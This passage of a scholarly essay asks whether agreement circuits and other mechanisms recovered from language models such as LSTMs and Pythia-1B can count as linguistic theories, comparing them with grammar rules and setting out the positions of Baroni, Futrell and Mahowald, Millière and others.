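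Later work also casts doubt on whether the comparison with people was fair. The Milan students had 40 practice sentences at the start of each session and feedback after every answer, but the networks had neither. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Lampinen put example sentences in the prompts of two Chinchilla language models. With just two examples, the 7-billion-parameter model did at least as well as people, and the 70-billion-parameter model did better on almost all the nested structures. Millière adds Lampinen's finding that people perform near chance the first few times they encounter the difficult structures, even after training. Practice might therefore also explain some of the gap between the students and the LSTM.

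LSTMs remain relevant to the study of human reading despite the success of larger transformers. Lappin cites Oh and Linzen's argument that current models surpass people because they have perfect access to long stretches of earlier text, while people's limited memory makes distant dependencies hard for them. Like people, an LSTM has to store information as it processes text, so its failures may be a better source of hypotheses about human memory than a transformer's. Baroni likewise considers transformers less plausible than recurrent networks as models of human language processing, because transformers can process large amounts of text in parallel.

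### Four years for one construction

Baroni presents the two LSTM studies as an example for the field. In his view, a good linguistic theory should predict patterns nobody has examined yet. Most studies of networks check whether a model has learned something linguists already know, such as ordinary English agreement, which he calls a sanity check. To get a new prediction, researchers need to understand how the network's mechanism causes its behaviour. The LSTM's behaviour alone would have given them little reason to expect trouble with the inner verb, but they had reason to expect it once they found that two units handled most of the long-distance agreement.

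The work took about four years and covered a single construction. Baroni concedes that many researchers would consider the LSTM obsolete by the end of that period, and that studying one construction may look quaint beside test suites that cover dozens of phenomena. By his count, 12 of the 13 relevant papers at a 2018 workshop on analysing language networks studied LSTMs. At the 2020 workshop, all nine relevant papers studied transformers, and only two also included LSTMs. None of the nine gave a linguistic reason for choosing the transformer.

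He nevertheless wants more studies of this kind, and hopes that newer intervention methods will make them faster. Finding candidate mechanisms probably takes less time now, but a human experiment still needs carefully matched sentences, participants and a prediction that competing theories don't share. No one has yet tested Boguraev and Mahowald's hypothesis about "and" in such an experiment.

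## A recovered agreement mechanism compared with a grammar's agreement rule

Agreement is the best case for directly comparing a grammar with a network, because linguists have a compact rule for it and Yao and colleagues found a circuit for it with few enough components to list.

### Two accounts of one sentence

A common way to write the rule gives each phrase a feature, num, whose value is singular (sg) or plural (pl):

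```
S          →  NP[num=x] VP[num=x]
NP[num=x]  →  Det N[num=x] (PP)
PP         →  P NP[num=y]
VP[num=x]  →  (Adv) V[num=x]
```

VP is a verb phrase, Det a word like "the", P a preposition and Adv an adverb. Items in round brackets are optional. As in the eight-word grammar, a letter such as x keeps one value within a rule. The running sentence comes out like this:

```
S
NP[pl] VP[pl]                     (x = pl)
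Det N[pl] PP VP[pl]
The keys PP VP[pl]
The keys P NP[sg] VP[pl]          (y = sg)
The keys to the cabinet VP[pl]
The keys to the cabinet rust
```

*"The keys to the cabinet rusts" has no derivation, because x would have to be plural and singular at once. The same four rules also produce a longer sentence:

```
[S [NP:pl The keys [PP to [NP:sg the cabinet
                          [PP near [NP:pl the doors]]]]]
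   [VP:pl often rust]]
```

Each of the three noun phrases has its own number, but only the outermost one shares a rule with the verb phrase, so neither "cabinet" nor "doors" can affect the verb's number. The word "often" makes no difference either.

In Pythia-1B, the circuit that Yao and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. At the subject, ten neurons become active if the noun is plural and stay near zero if it is singular. One of them, in layer 5, averages 3.31 for plural nouns and −0.10 for singular ones.
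2. An attention head in layer 13 copies this signal to the last word before the verb, here "cabinet".
3. If the signal is plural, a neuron in layer 14 becomes active. It makes "are", "were" and "have" more likely and "is", "was" and "has" less likely. If the signal is singular, another neuron in that layer does the reverse, with help from a third.
4. Five more neurons push towards the wrong form and weaken the preference a little.

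### The five tests

The grammar is explicit because anyone can apply it with pencil and paper. The circuit's first step requires the reader to find the subject, which was the weakness of school grammars. The later steps depend on numbers inside the network. An activation of 3.31, for example, affects the verb only through weights that the list leaves out. Without the numbers, the steps reduce to "if the subject is plural, prefer 'are'", which is the grammar's rule without its account of what a subject is.

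Coverage is harder to compare because the circuit's scores measure how much of the model's preference the circuit controls. A sufficiency of 82% doesn't mean that the circuit gets 82% of sentences right. The four rules fail on "a lot of the boys are", and a linguist would have to add something for such phrases. The circuit does well on some long subjects from Wikipedia, such as "The number of pilots licensed by the CAA to fly powered aircraft in 2005", but much less well when an adverb precedes the verb.

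Both accounts generalise to new words. The grammar's rule applies to any noun whose number is in the dictionary. Yao and colleagues checked the ten neurons on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and 144 words of other kinds, far more than the 16 nouns used to find the circuit. The circuit also needs something like a dictionary, because an earlier part of the network has to encode "keys" as plural before the ten neurons can pass its number on.

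A researcher can predict the effects of interventions from the circuit alone. Predicting them from the grammar first requires an alignment map to specify which activations correspond to x. The single direction in the head's output is a good candidate.

Neither account has yet passed the fifth test, which requires new predictions about language or speakers. The grammar's rule is decades old. Lakretz and colleagues derived a prediction about people from their recurrent network, but nobody has done the same with the Pythia-1B circuit. The circuit might predict which phrases cause more agreement errors. If "singular" is just the absence of a plural signal, only a plural attractor has a signal that could reach the verb by mistake, so "the key to the cabinets" should cause more errors than "the keys to the cabinet". People do show this pattern, but psychologists already knew that, so the circuit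 would at best explain a known result.

### What the rule covers and the circuit leaves out

The grammar defines the subject as the noun phrase that combines with a verb phrase to form a sentence, and the circuit has no counterpart to this definition. The definition doesn't refer to the subject's position, so it applies whether the subject is the second word or the tenth.

The grammar also handles agreement at any depth. Two more rules add relative clauses:

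```
NP[num=x]  →  Det N[num=x] RC
RC         →  that NP[num=z] V[num=z]
```

They give "The key that the guards carry rusts", in which z is plural and x is singular. The noun phrase inside the clause can contain another relative clause with its own variable, and this nesting can continue without limit. None of Yao and colleagues' test sentences contained two verbs that had to agree with different subjects, so we don't know whether the circuit can track the grammatical number of two subjects without confusing them.

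Some evidence about depth comes from much smaller networks. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could read nesting depth from the activations, but removing the directions they used had almost no effect on the predictions. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when attention to a random position was blocked.

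The grammar also works without counting levels, by applying the same rule at each one. An attention head that finds the right partner at every depth does something similar. Sharma and colleagues also trained such transformers to match a verb to its subject in sentences with up to three attractors. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. But each sentence had only one subject and one verb, so these results don't test nested agreement.

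A grammar's rules also have to work together. In "Which keys does the guard say rust?", the subject of "rust" is "which keys", at the front of the sentence. The agreement rule and a rule for displaced phrases together give the plural verb, so this case needs no special rule. In "Are the keys to the cabinet rusty?", the verb comes before its subject. A model that processes text from left to right has to produce "are" before it reaches "keys", then make the noun agree with it. The agreement rule has no direction, so it covers both orders once another rule has moved the verb. The circuit only carries number from a noun to a later verb.

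### What the circuit covers and the rule leaves out

The rule makes "The guard is" and "The guard near the doctors is" equally grammatical. Pythia-1B typically favors the correct verb by about 660 to 1 in the first pattern and 32 to 1 in the second. When Yao and colleagues tested the second pattern with 36 other verbs, most of them less common in that position, the ratio was about 9 to 1. The rule doesn't allow for degrees of grammaticality, but an account based on signal strength could explain such differences.

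The rule doesn't predict errors either. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) tracked errors across ten training runs of each of several Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. At first the models preferred the more frequent form of each verb, such as "is" over "are" but "admire" over "admires". Next they began to match the verb to the noun just before it, which raised accuracy in easy sentences but lowered it in sentences such as "The key near the cabinets is". Finally, accuracy improved in all types of sentence. Average accuracy showed little of these changes because the gains and losses partly cancelled out.

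The middle phase is hard to explain if attraction errors come from a stray plural signal. For verbs other than "be", accuracy also fell after beginnings such as "The athletes near the bike", where the attractor is singular and has no such signal. These were smaller models at an early stage of training, so the explanation could still be right for Pythia-1B's final circuit. Michaelov and Arnett found the phases from the models' output alone, so a circuit would add more if it explained why the models move from one phase to the next.

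Linguists explain errors with a separate theory of how people use the grammar, so it would be unfair to count these omissions against the grammar itself. One such theory is that readers sometimes retrieve the wrong noun from memory. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) applies it to errors like "The key to the cabinets are rusty", where the reader is looking for a plural subject and "cabinets" is plural but not the subject. The circuit should therefore be compared with the rule and such a theory together.

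The circuit also describes a sequence of events. The order of steps in a grammar's derivation doesn't correspond to anything in time, and one could equally start from the words and work up to S.

### Whether linguists put the categories there

Yao and colleagues varied only the number of the subject, looked for neurons at the subject, and measured the network's preference for one verb form over another. This design could hardly find anything except information about number passing from the subject to the verb. It can show where the network handles number, but the concepts "number" and "subject" came from linguists.

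Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this objection in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*. They argue that a language model has no reason to treat grammatical relations differently from any other pattern that helps it predict words. For example, English allows "He made her sad" and "He drove her crazy" but not "He drove her sad". A model can learn which adjectives occur with "drive" without the underlying rule a linguist might look for. Nastase and colleagues take the same view of agreement in "the keys to the cabinet were missing". In their view, models learn conventions, which are complex regularities based on experience, rather than rules, which are compact statements that extend beyond experience. They add that no formal criteria identify subjects in every language.

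The Pythia-1B results partly support each side. A single direction that carries number for many nouns and verbs is compact and looks more like a rule than a list of adjectives does. The circuit's failure after "often" looks more like a convention, because a general rule wouldn't depend on which kind of word comes before the verb.

How researchers measure a category can also make it look more uniform. Gidi and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed with the right verb form. They then scored each attention head by how much it raised the model's score for the right form and, separately, by how much it restored that form's lead over the wrong one. Languages with agreement looked more alike on the second measure, which isolates the contrast that linguists define. The similarity is real, but it is so clear partly because of what the researchers chose to measure.

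One reply is that a hypothesis can fail even if its categories come from linguists. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) studies four attention heads in GPT-2 that earlier researchers picked out because they attend from verbs to their subjects. If GPT-2 uses these heads to find the subject, making them attend only to another noun should make the model treat that noun as the subject. Each test sentence, such as "The flower by the bed is", has one continuation that suits the subject ("blooming") and one that suits the other noun ("made").

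For each sentence, P is the probability of "blooming" when those two words are the only choices. The subject preference is

σ = (P in the full sentence − P after "The bed is") / (P after "The flower is" − P after "The bed is")

If P were 0.7 for the full sentence, 0.1 for "The bed is" and 0.9 for "The flower is", σ would be (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. A σ of 1 means that the model continues as if the flower were the only noun, and a σ of 0 means that it continues as if the bed were.

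When the four heads could attend only to the wrong noun, the average σ fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly treated the flower as the subject. Random sets of four other heads had a larger effect in 12% of comparisons, too many to conclude that these four are special. On a second measure, which used all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, just low enough to count as significant.

This result counts against a natural hypothesis, but it only partly supports the reply. The experiment rejected a claim about four heads, and it relied on the category "subject" to decide which noun was correct. Another part of GPT-2 may identify subjects, and Timkey and Linzen mention such redundancy as a possible explanation. Kumon and Yanaka's negative result for "any" is stronger evidence against a category, because they found no mechanism shared by the contexts that linguists had tried to unite.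 Even so, a negative result may not suggest a better category.

The other reply is that some methods, such as sparse autoencoders, find features without labels. Marks and colleagues used them to find features for plurals and relative clauses, but they selected the features by their effect on the choice between singular and plural verbs, then named them in grammatical terms. Chi and colleagues' clusters come closer to an independent discovery, because they didn't always follow the annotators' labels. But they trained the probe behind those clusters on trees that linguists drew.

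Researchers could select features by how much they matter for predicting words in general, group them by their effects, and only then compare the groups with grammatical categories. This would keep linguistic categories out of the search, but they could still affect the interpretation, because a person would have to work out what the members of each group have in common and could easily dismiss a group that matched no familiar category as noise.

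### How much of syntax the studies cover

A grammar needs rules for much more than agreement. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews studies of syntax in transformers up to July 2025, so its figures leave out work from 2026, including that of Yao and colleagues.

| What they counted | Figure |
|---|---|
| Papers | 337 |
| Individual results | 3,074 |
| Papers on internal mechanisms | 140 |
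| Different models | 54 |
| Groups of phenomena | 11 |
| Papers that tested only English | 69% |
| Results for BERT and its variants | 58% |
| Studies that used interventions | 19% |

Most of the research concerns sentence trees, agreement, parts of speech, hierarchical structure and word order. Far fewer papers cover filler–gap dependencies, negation, or the relation between pronouns and the nouns they refer to. 62% of papers study just one group of phenomena. Accuracy scores from outside the standard benchmarks cover 113 languages, but 77% of the scores for agreement and similar features come from a single study. Models do worse in languages with fewer digital resources, and accuracy drops by about 7 percentage points for each step down the scale Graichen and colleagues used.

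Of the 140 papers on internal mechanisms, 79% report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, though the reviewers acknowledge that journals and conferences may favour positive results. The reviewers also tried to combine the papers' findings about the mechanisms themselves, but after they sorted the papers by method and phenomenon, the groups were too small and too varied. Researchers have many separate findings, usually about different models, and no way yet to combine them into a description of how one model handles a whole sentence.

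The models are also small. Pythia-1B has one billion parameters, the model in which Marks and colleagues annotated a circuit has 70 million, and the bracket models have fewer than 140,000. GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and the companies behind the strongest current models don't publish their sizes. A larger model might handle agreement more uniformly, perhaps by using the same components with and without an adverb. But it could also use many more routes from subject to verb, which could make a list of its components much longer than the one for Pythia-1B.

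## Arguments over whether recovered mechanisms can be a linguistic theory

Researchers could trace every component that Pythia-1B uses for agreement and still disagree about whether they had a linguistic theory. This disagreement is older than language models. Michael McCloskey argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that a neural network that simulates a human ability is not yet a theory of that ability, and Baroni cites him for the classic objection that networks are black boxes. The objection is plausible because people also handle English well, and nobody calls a speaker a theory of English. Linguists would still have to explain a network that behaved exactly like a speaker.

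### The trained network as a grammar

Baroni agrees that symbolic theories are easier to inspect but still counts a network as a theory. In his view, an untrained architecture is a general theory that defines a space of possible grammars, and training on English picks one of them. He considers the trained network a grammar because it can predict whether an idealised speaker would accept a given sentence.

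This would mean little if every architecture learned the same thing from the same data. Baroni therefore draws on an experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni, who trained networks on just four examples:

```
aabaa → b     bbabb → a     aaaaa → a     bbbbb → b
```

The training data fit two rules, one that outputs the middle symbol and one that outputs the third. The new input "aaabaaa" distinguishes these rules because its middle symbol is b and its third is a. Transformers and LSTMs with attention strongly favored the middle symbol, while LSTMs without attention and convolutional networks, another older design, strongly favored the third. Each architecture therefore builds its own assumptions into learning, as a linguist's theory does.

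A network's probability for a single sentence is hard to use as a measure of grammaticality. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as likely because its words are more common. Minimal pairs largely avoid this problem, but a grammar should also determine whether a sentence is grammatical without comparing it to another. Treating GPT-2 as a grammar of English therefore requires an additional rule for turning probabilities into judgements, and Baroni acknowledges that researchers still debate how to do this.

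He also concedes much of McCloskey's point. He expects few new predictions from a network until researchers understand its mechanism, as he and his colleagues came to understand the LSTM's. Formal syntax already makes such predictions, for example about which orders of adverbs and adjectives languages allow.

He suggests that the focus on agreement may be misguided, because existing grammars already handle it well. Networks might contribute more where the rules are fuzzy, as in words with several related meanings. Mechanisms recovered there would have fewer established rules to compete with, but would probably be harder to write down.

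### Grammar as a real pattern

Futrell and Mahowald don't think a grammar has to match anything in a network's circuits. They call grammatical structure a real pattern, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a regularity that counts as real because it permits compressed description and prediction. Dennett imagined aliens who use atomic physics alone to predict that a clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, without knowing that a person wants coffee. Their predictions are perfect, but they miss a much shorter account that would also work for other people. Futrell and Mahowald see the same fault in an account of agreement that lists neural circuits and never mentions subjects.

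They illustrate compression with the fraction 3227/555, which is 5.8144144144…, with 144 repeating forever. Anyone who notices the pattern can work out, without doing the division, that the millionth digit after the decimal point is 4.

In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, the philosophers Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask whether the patterns of grammar are in the sentences people produce or in their minds. They also suggest that Futrell and Mahowald may have the levels reversed. One of Dennett's examples was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. A live cell survives, for instance, only if two or three of its neighbours are alive. These rules produce complicated shapes, some of which move across the grid. If language works like this, formal grammar is the simple system underneath, and the messy statistics of usage emerge from it.

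Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs are a better comparison. People believe that the moon is not cheese even if they have never thought about it, so there may be nothing in their heads that corresponds to this belief. Attributing it to them still helps predict what they will say. The reply explains how a grammar could be real without a matching mechanism, but it doesn't establish that language is more like beliefs than like the Game of Life. It also leaves open whether the theory is about speakers, which would require evidence about minds, or only about English, for which a pattern in sentences would be enough.

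On the real-patterns view, a grammatical category such as "subject" can be real whether or not a circuit matches it. Failing to find a matching circuit is therefore not evidence against the category, but interpretability also matters less, because finding one isn't needed to show that the category is real. Futrell and Mahowald accept this and value mechanisms mainly for what they suggest about how brains might process language. On their view, the evidence against a category would be an equally short description that predicted behaviour equally well without it.

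### An imaginary neuron for c-command

To show what interpretability could contribute, Futrell and Mahowald imagine an ideal result about c-command, a relation used in many syntactic rules. A word or phrase c-commands whatever it combines with and everything inside that. In "Mary admires herself", "Mary" combines with "admires herself" and so c-commands "herself". In "Mary's mother admires herself", "Mary" combines only with the rest of "Mary's mother", so it does not c-command "herself", and "herself" has to refer to the mother. In the running sentence, the whole subject c-commands the verb, but "the cabinet" does not.

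Suppose researchers compute a representation for every pair of words in a sentence and find one neuron that is positive whenever the first word c-commands the second, and negative otherwise. Futrell and Mahowald would conclude that c-command is useful for predicting English, since the model learned it without instruction, and that learning it takes little built-in knowledge of language. Researchers could also compare theories of syntax by checking which relations the model represents most clearly. Most importantly, they would have an example of how a system of connected neurons, such as a brain, can represent an abstract relation.

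Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, accept that experiments on models count against the claim that nobody could learn syntax from data, even in principle. But the usual argument for innate grammar is about children. They hear far less language than a model reads, and many grammars fit what they hear, yet they reliably arrive at the right one without explicit correction. A model trained on much of the internet does not directly challenge that argument.

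If researchers found no such neuron, the method might have missed it, people might need c-command although models don't, or neither might need it. A negative result would therefore be much less informative than a positive one. Futrell and Mahowald add that no real experiment would give such a clean result.

Researchers would have to intervene even on this neuron to show that the model uses it. After "Mary's brother admires", the model should prefer "himself". If the model uses the neuron, making it positive for "Mary" and the missing word should make "herself" more likely.

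### Algorithms instead of patterns

Millière, in his own commentary, expects more from work on mechanisms. He thinks "real pattern" is too permissive because many stable statistical regularities would qualify. For example, verbs usually match the noun just before them. This generalisation is short and useful, but no linguist would accept it as the agreement rule. Millière takes linguistic theories to be hypotheses about algorithms, the steps by which a system builds and transforms structures. An algorithm is more abstract than a circuit, so two networks can carry out the same algorithm with different parts. This fits the ten runs of Pythia-410M, each of which ended with a different leading attention head.

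His test is causal abstraction, the method that could separate rules A and B. He would allow only fairly simple maps, to exclude those that fit any rule, and would require the algorithm to predict the network's behavior on unfamiliar sentences and under new interventions. He thinks that finding the linguists' algorithm in the network would support that algorithm as a robust solution to a hard problem, while finding a different one might lead linguists to reconsider what people do.

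One difficulty is that a generative grammar, as Chomsky defined it, is not a procedure that speakers follow, and many procedures can apply the same grammar. Finding an unfamiliar procedure in a network would therefore not refute the grammar. Millière's proposal fits theories of sentence processing better, because those theories describe how people parse sentences and retrieve words from memory.

Another difficulty is that people may not use the mechanisms found in networks. Futrell and Mahowald defend the step from networks to people with Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's principle that a problem with many competing demands has few solutions, so different systems are likely to find similar ones. There are scores of ways to sort a list of numbers, but probably far fewer ways to see or to use language. Philip Resnik objects in his commentary that sharks and dolphins catch similar prey differently,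 sharks by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from studying sharks. They probably would, but this defends networks as a source of ideas and gives no reason to expect networks and people to use the same algorithm.

Futrell and Mahowald also doubt that the algorithms will be clean. Both networks and brains spread their computations over many parts. They argue that if linguistic competence required a circuit that carried out a function exactly, nobody would find competence in a brain either.

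### Optimality Theory and its return to networks

Baroni points out that one symbolic theory, Optimality Theory, did grow out of work on neural networks. Alan Prince and Paul Smolensky developed it in the early 1990s. In a network, many connections push towards different outputs at once, and the result is a compromise. Optimality Theory uses ranked constraints instead, and a language can break a constraint to satisfy a higher-ranked one.

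This example uses an invented word, "kat", and three constraints: syllables must not end in a consonant, speakers must not drop sounds, and speakers must not add sounds. An asterisk marks a broken constraint.

| Pronunciation | No final consonant | Drop nothing | Add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| kat | * | | |
| ka | | * | |
| kata | | | * |

Each pronunciation breaks one constraint, so the one that breaks the lowest-ranked constraint wins. The six possible rankings give three kinds of language. "Katat" cannot win under any ranking, because it breaks the same constraint as "kat" plus another. The theory is therefore explicit and predicts which languages should not exist.

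Optimality Theory is a limited precedent, because Prince and Smolensky took a general idea from how networks could implement constraints and did not extract the constraints themselves from a trained network. Baroni wonders whether LSTMs or transformers could inspire another symbolic theory in this way, perhaps one based on storing and retrieving information instead of on trees.

R. Thomas McCoy describes the reverse process in his commentary. He and his colleagues trained a network on many artificial languages that followed an Optimality Theory account of syllables, until it had learned what they had in common. It could then learn a new syllable pattern from 100 examples, where a standard network needed 20,000, and apply the pattern to words longer than any it had seen. It could also learn languages that the theory forbids, but only with far more data, so the theory's strict bans had become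 biases in the network.

McCoy concludes that the success of language models does not favour usage-based theories over generative ones, because a network can implement either. Existing models may already contain parts of a generative theory, perhaps because of their architecture or their training on computer code. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is possible, and would call it "a striking victory for generativism" if a model with few built-in biases turned out to have learned such a theory. McCoy's experiment can't show that, since the researchers chose the training languages to teach the theory. But his networks would make a good test for interpretability methods, because researchers could check whether the methods recover constraints known to have shaped the training.

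### Models that predict without explaining

A network might also be scientifically useful before anyone understands its mechanism. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, argue that language models can be good models of language even though they fall short of being theories. Newton's account of gravity predicted Mercury's orbit well without a mechanism for how gravity acts across space, and thermometers gave precise readings decades before anyone had a successful theory of temperature. Ladyman and Nefdt say a good model captures some of a system's modal structure, which includes how the system would behave in circumstances nobody has yet observed. In their view, language models do this to the extent that they predict text beyond their training data.

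Some critics compare neural networks to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that could fit any planet's path and so revealed nothing about its real motion. Elliot Murphy and colleagues call the comparison apt in their commentary. Ladyman and Nefdt would find it less damning because, in their view, even an Earth-centred model captured some real structure, since people could use it to predict where planets would appear. Kepler's model captured more, since it also implied that Venus has a full set of phases, like the Moon. A language model may similarly make reliable predictions that still need a theory to explain them.

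It is less clear that such predictions are about grammar. Ladyman and Nefdt discuss an argument by the philosopher Gabe Dupre that speakers' competence differs in kind from what they say and write. For instance, people write "Met Poppy at the office", but many generative linguists would deny that this shows a rule allowing English sentences without subjects. An excellent model of text could therefore be a poor guide to the grammar. Ladyman and Nefdt answer that many linguists reject this strict division, and they themselves think language models are more likely to capture language in an abstract sense than to capture speakers' competence.

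### Whether a short explanation exists

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) warn that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. Futrell and Mahowald quote this warning and reply that linguistics has already found compact descriptions of complex behaviour, which anyone trying to explain a language model's behaviour will have to use or reinvent. Even if a whole model can't be explained that briefly, its grammar could be, since a grammar need not cover what the model knows about recipes or history.

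This reply is convincing about behaviour but not about mechanisms. A few lines of grammar can describe which verbs a model prefers even if the calculations behind those preferences have no short description. The Python programs that Lee and colleagues examined illustrate this risk, because they were long and tangled even though they only ranked symbols by frequency.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also call interpretability research reductionist. Williams and colleagues disagree, because they don't treat the lowest level of description as the most important. For similar reasons, they question whether it is a problem that the number of features a sparse autoencoder divides a model's activity into depends on the researchers' settings. On this view, a short, high-level account of grammatical agreement would be legitimate if it made correct predictions.

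### What each position would accept as evidence

Millière spells out his test. The other entries in this table follow from what each side argues.

| Position | Evidence of success | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| McCloskey's objection | People can state and use the account without running the network | The only way to get a prediction is to run the network |
| Baroni | The mechanism leads to a new prediction, which speakers confirm | The mechanism explains only what linguists already knew |
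| Futrell and Mahowald | Grammatical terms make accurate predictions shorter | An equally short account without those terms predicts as well |
| Millière | Interventions match the algorithm in unfamiliar sentences | The match depends on a complicated map or familiar sentences |
| McCoy | A network trained on ordinary text turns out to use a generative theory's structures | Its mechanisms work in some other way |
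| Ladyman and Nefdt | The model keeps predicting new language correctly | Its predictions fail outside text like its training data |

The same result can meet one of these standards and fail another. By Millière's standard, the 18-neuron circuit in Pythia-1B does not carry out the general agreement rule, because it works poorly when "often" comes before the verb. Futrell and Mahowald could still use the rule to describe the whole model, which handles the adverb well. Both conclusions would be right, but researchers could have learned from the model's output alone that the rule describes the whole model. For Baroni, the next step would be an experiment on whether an adverb before the verb also changes how often people make agreement errors.
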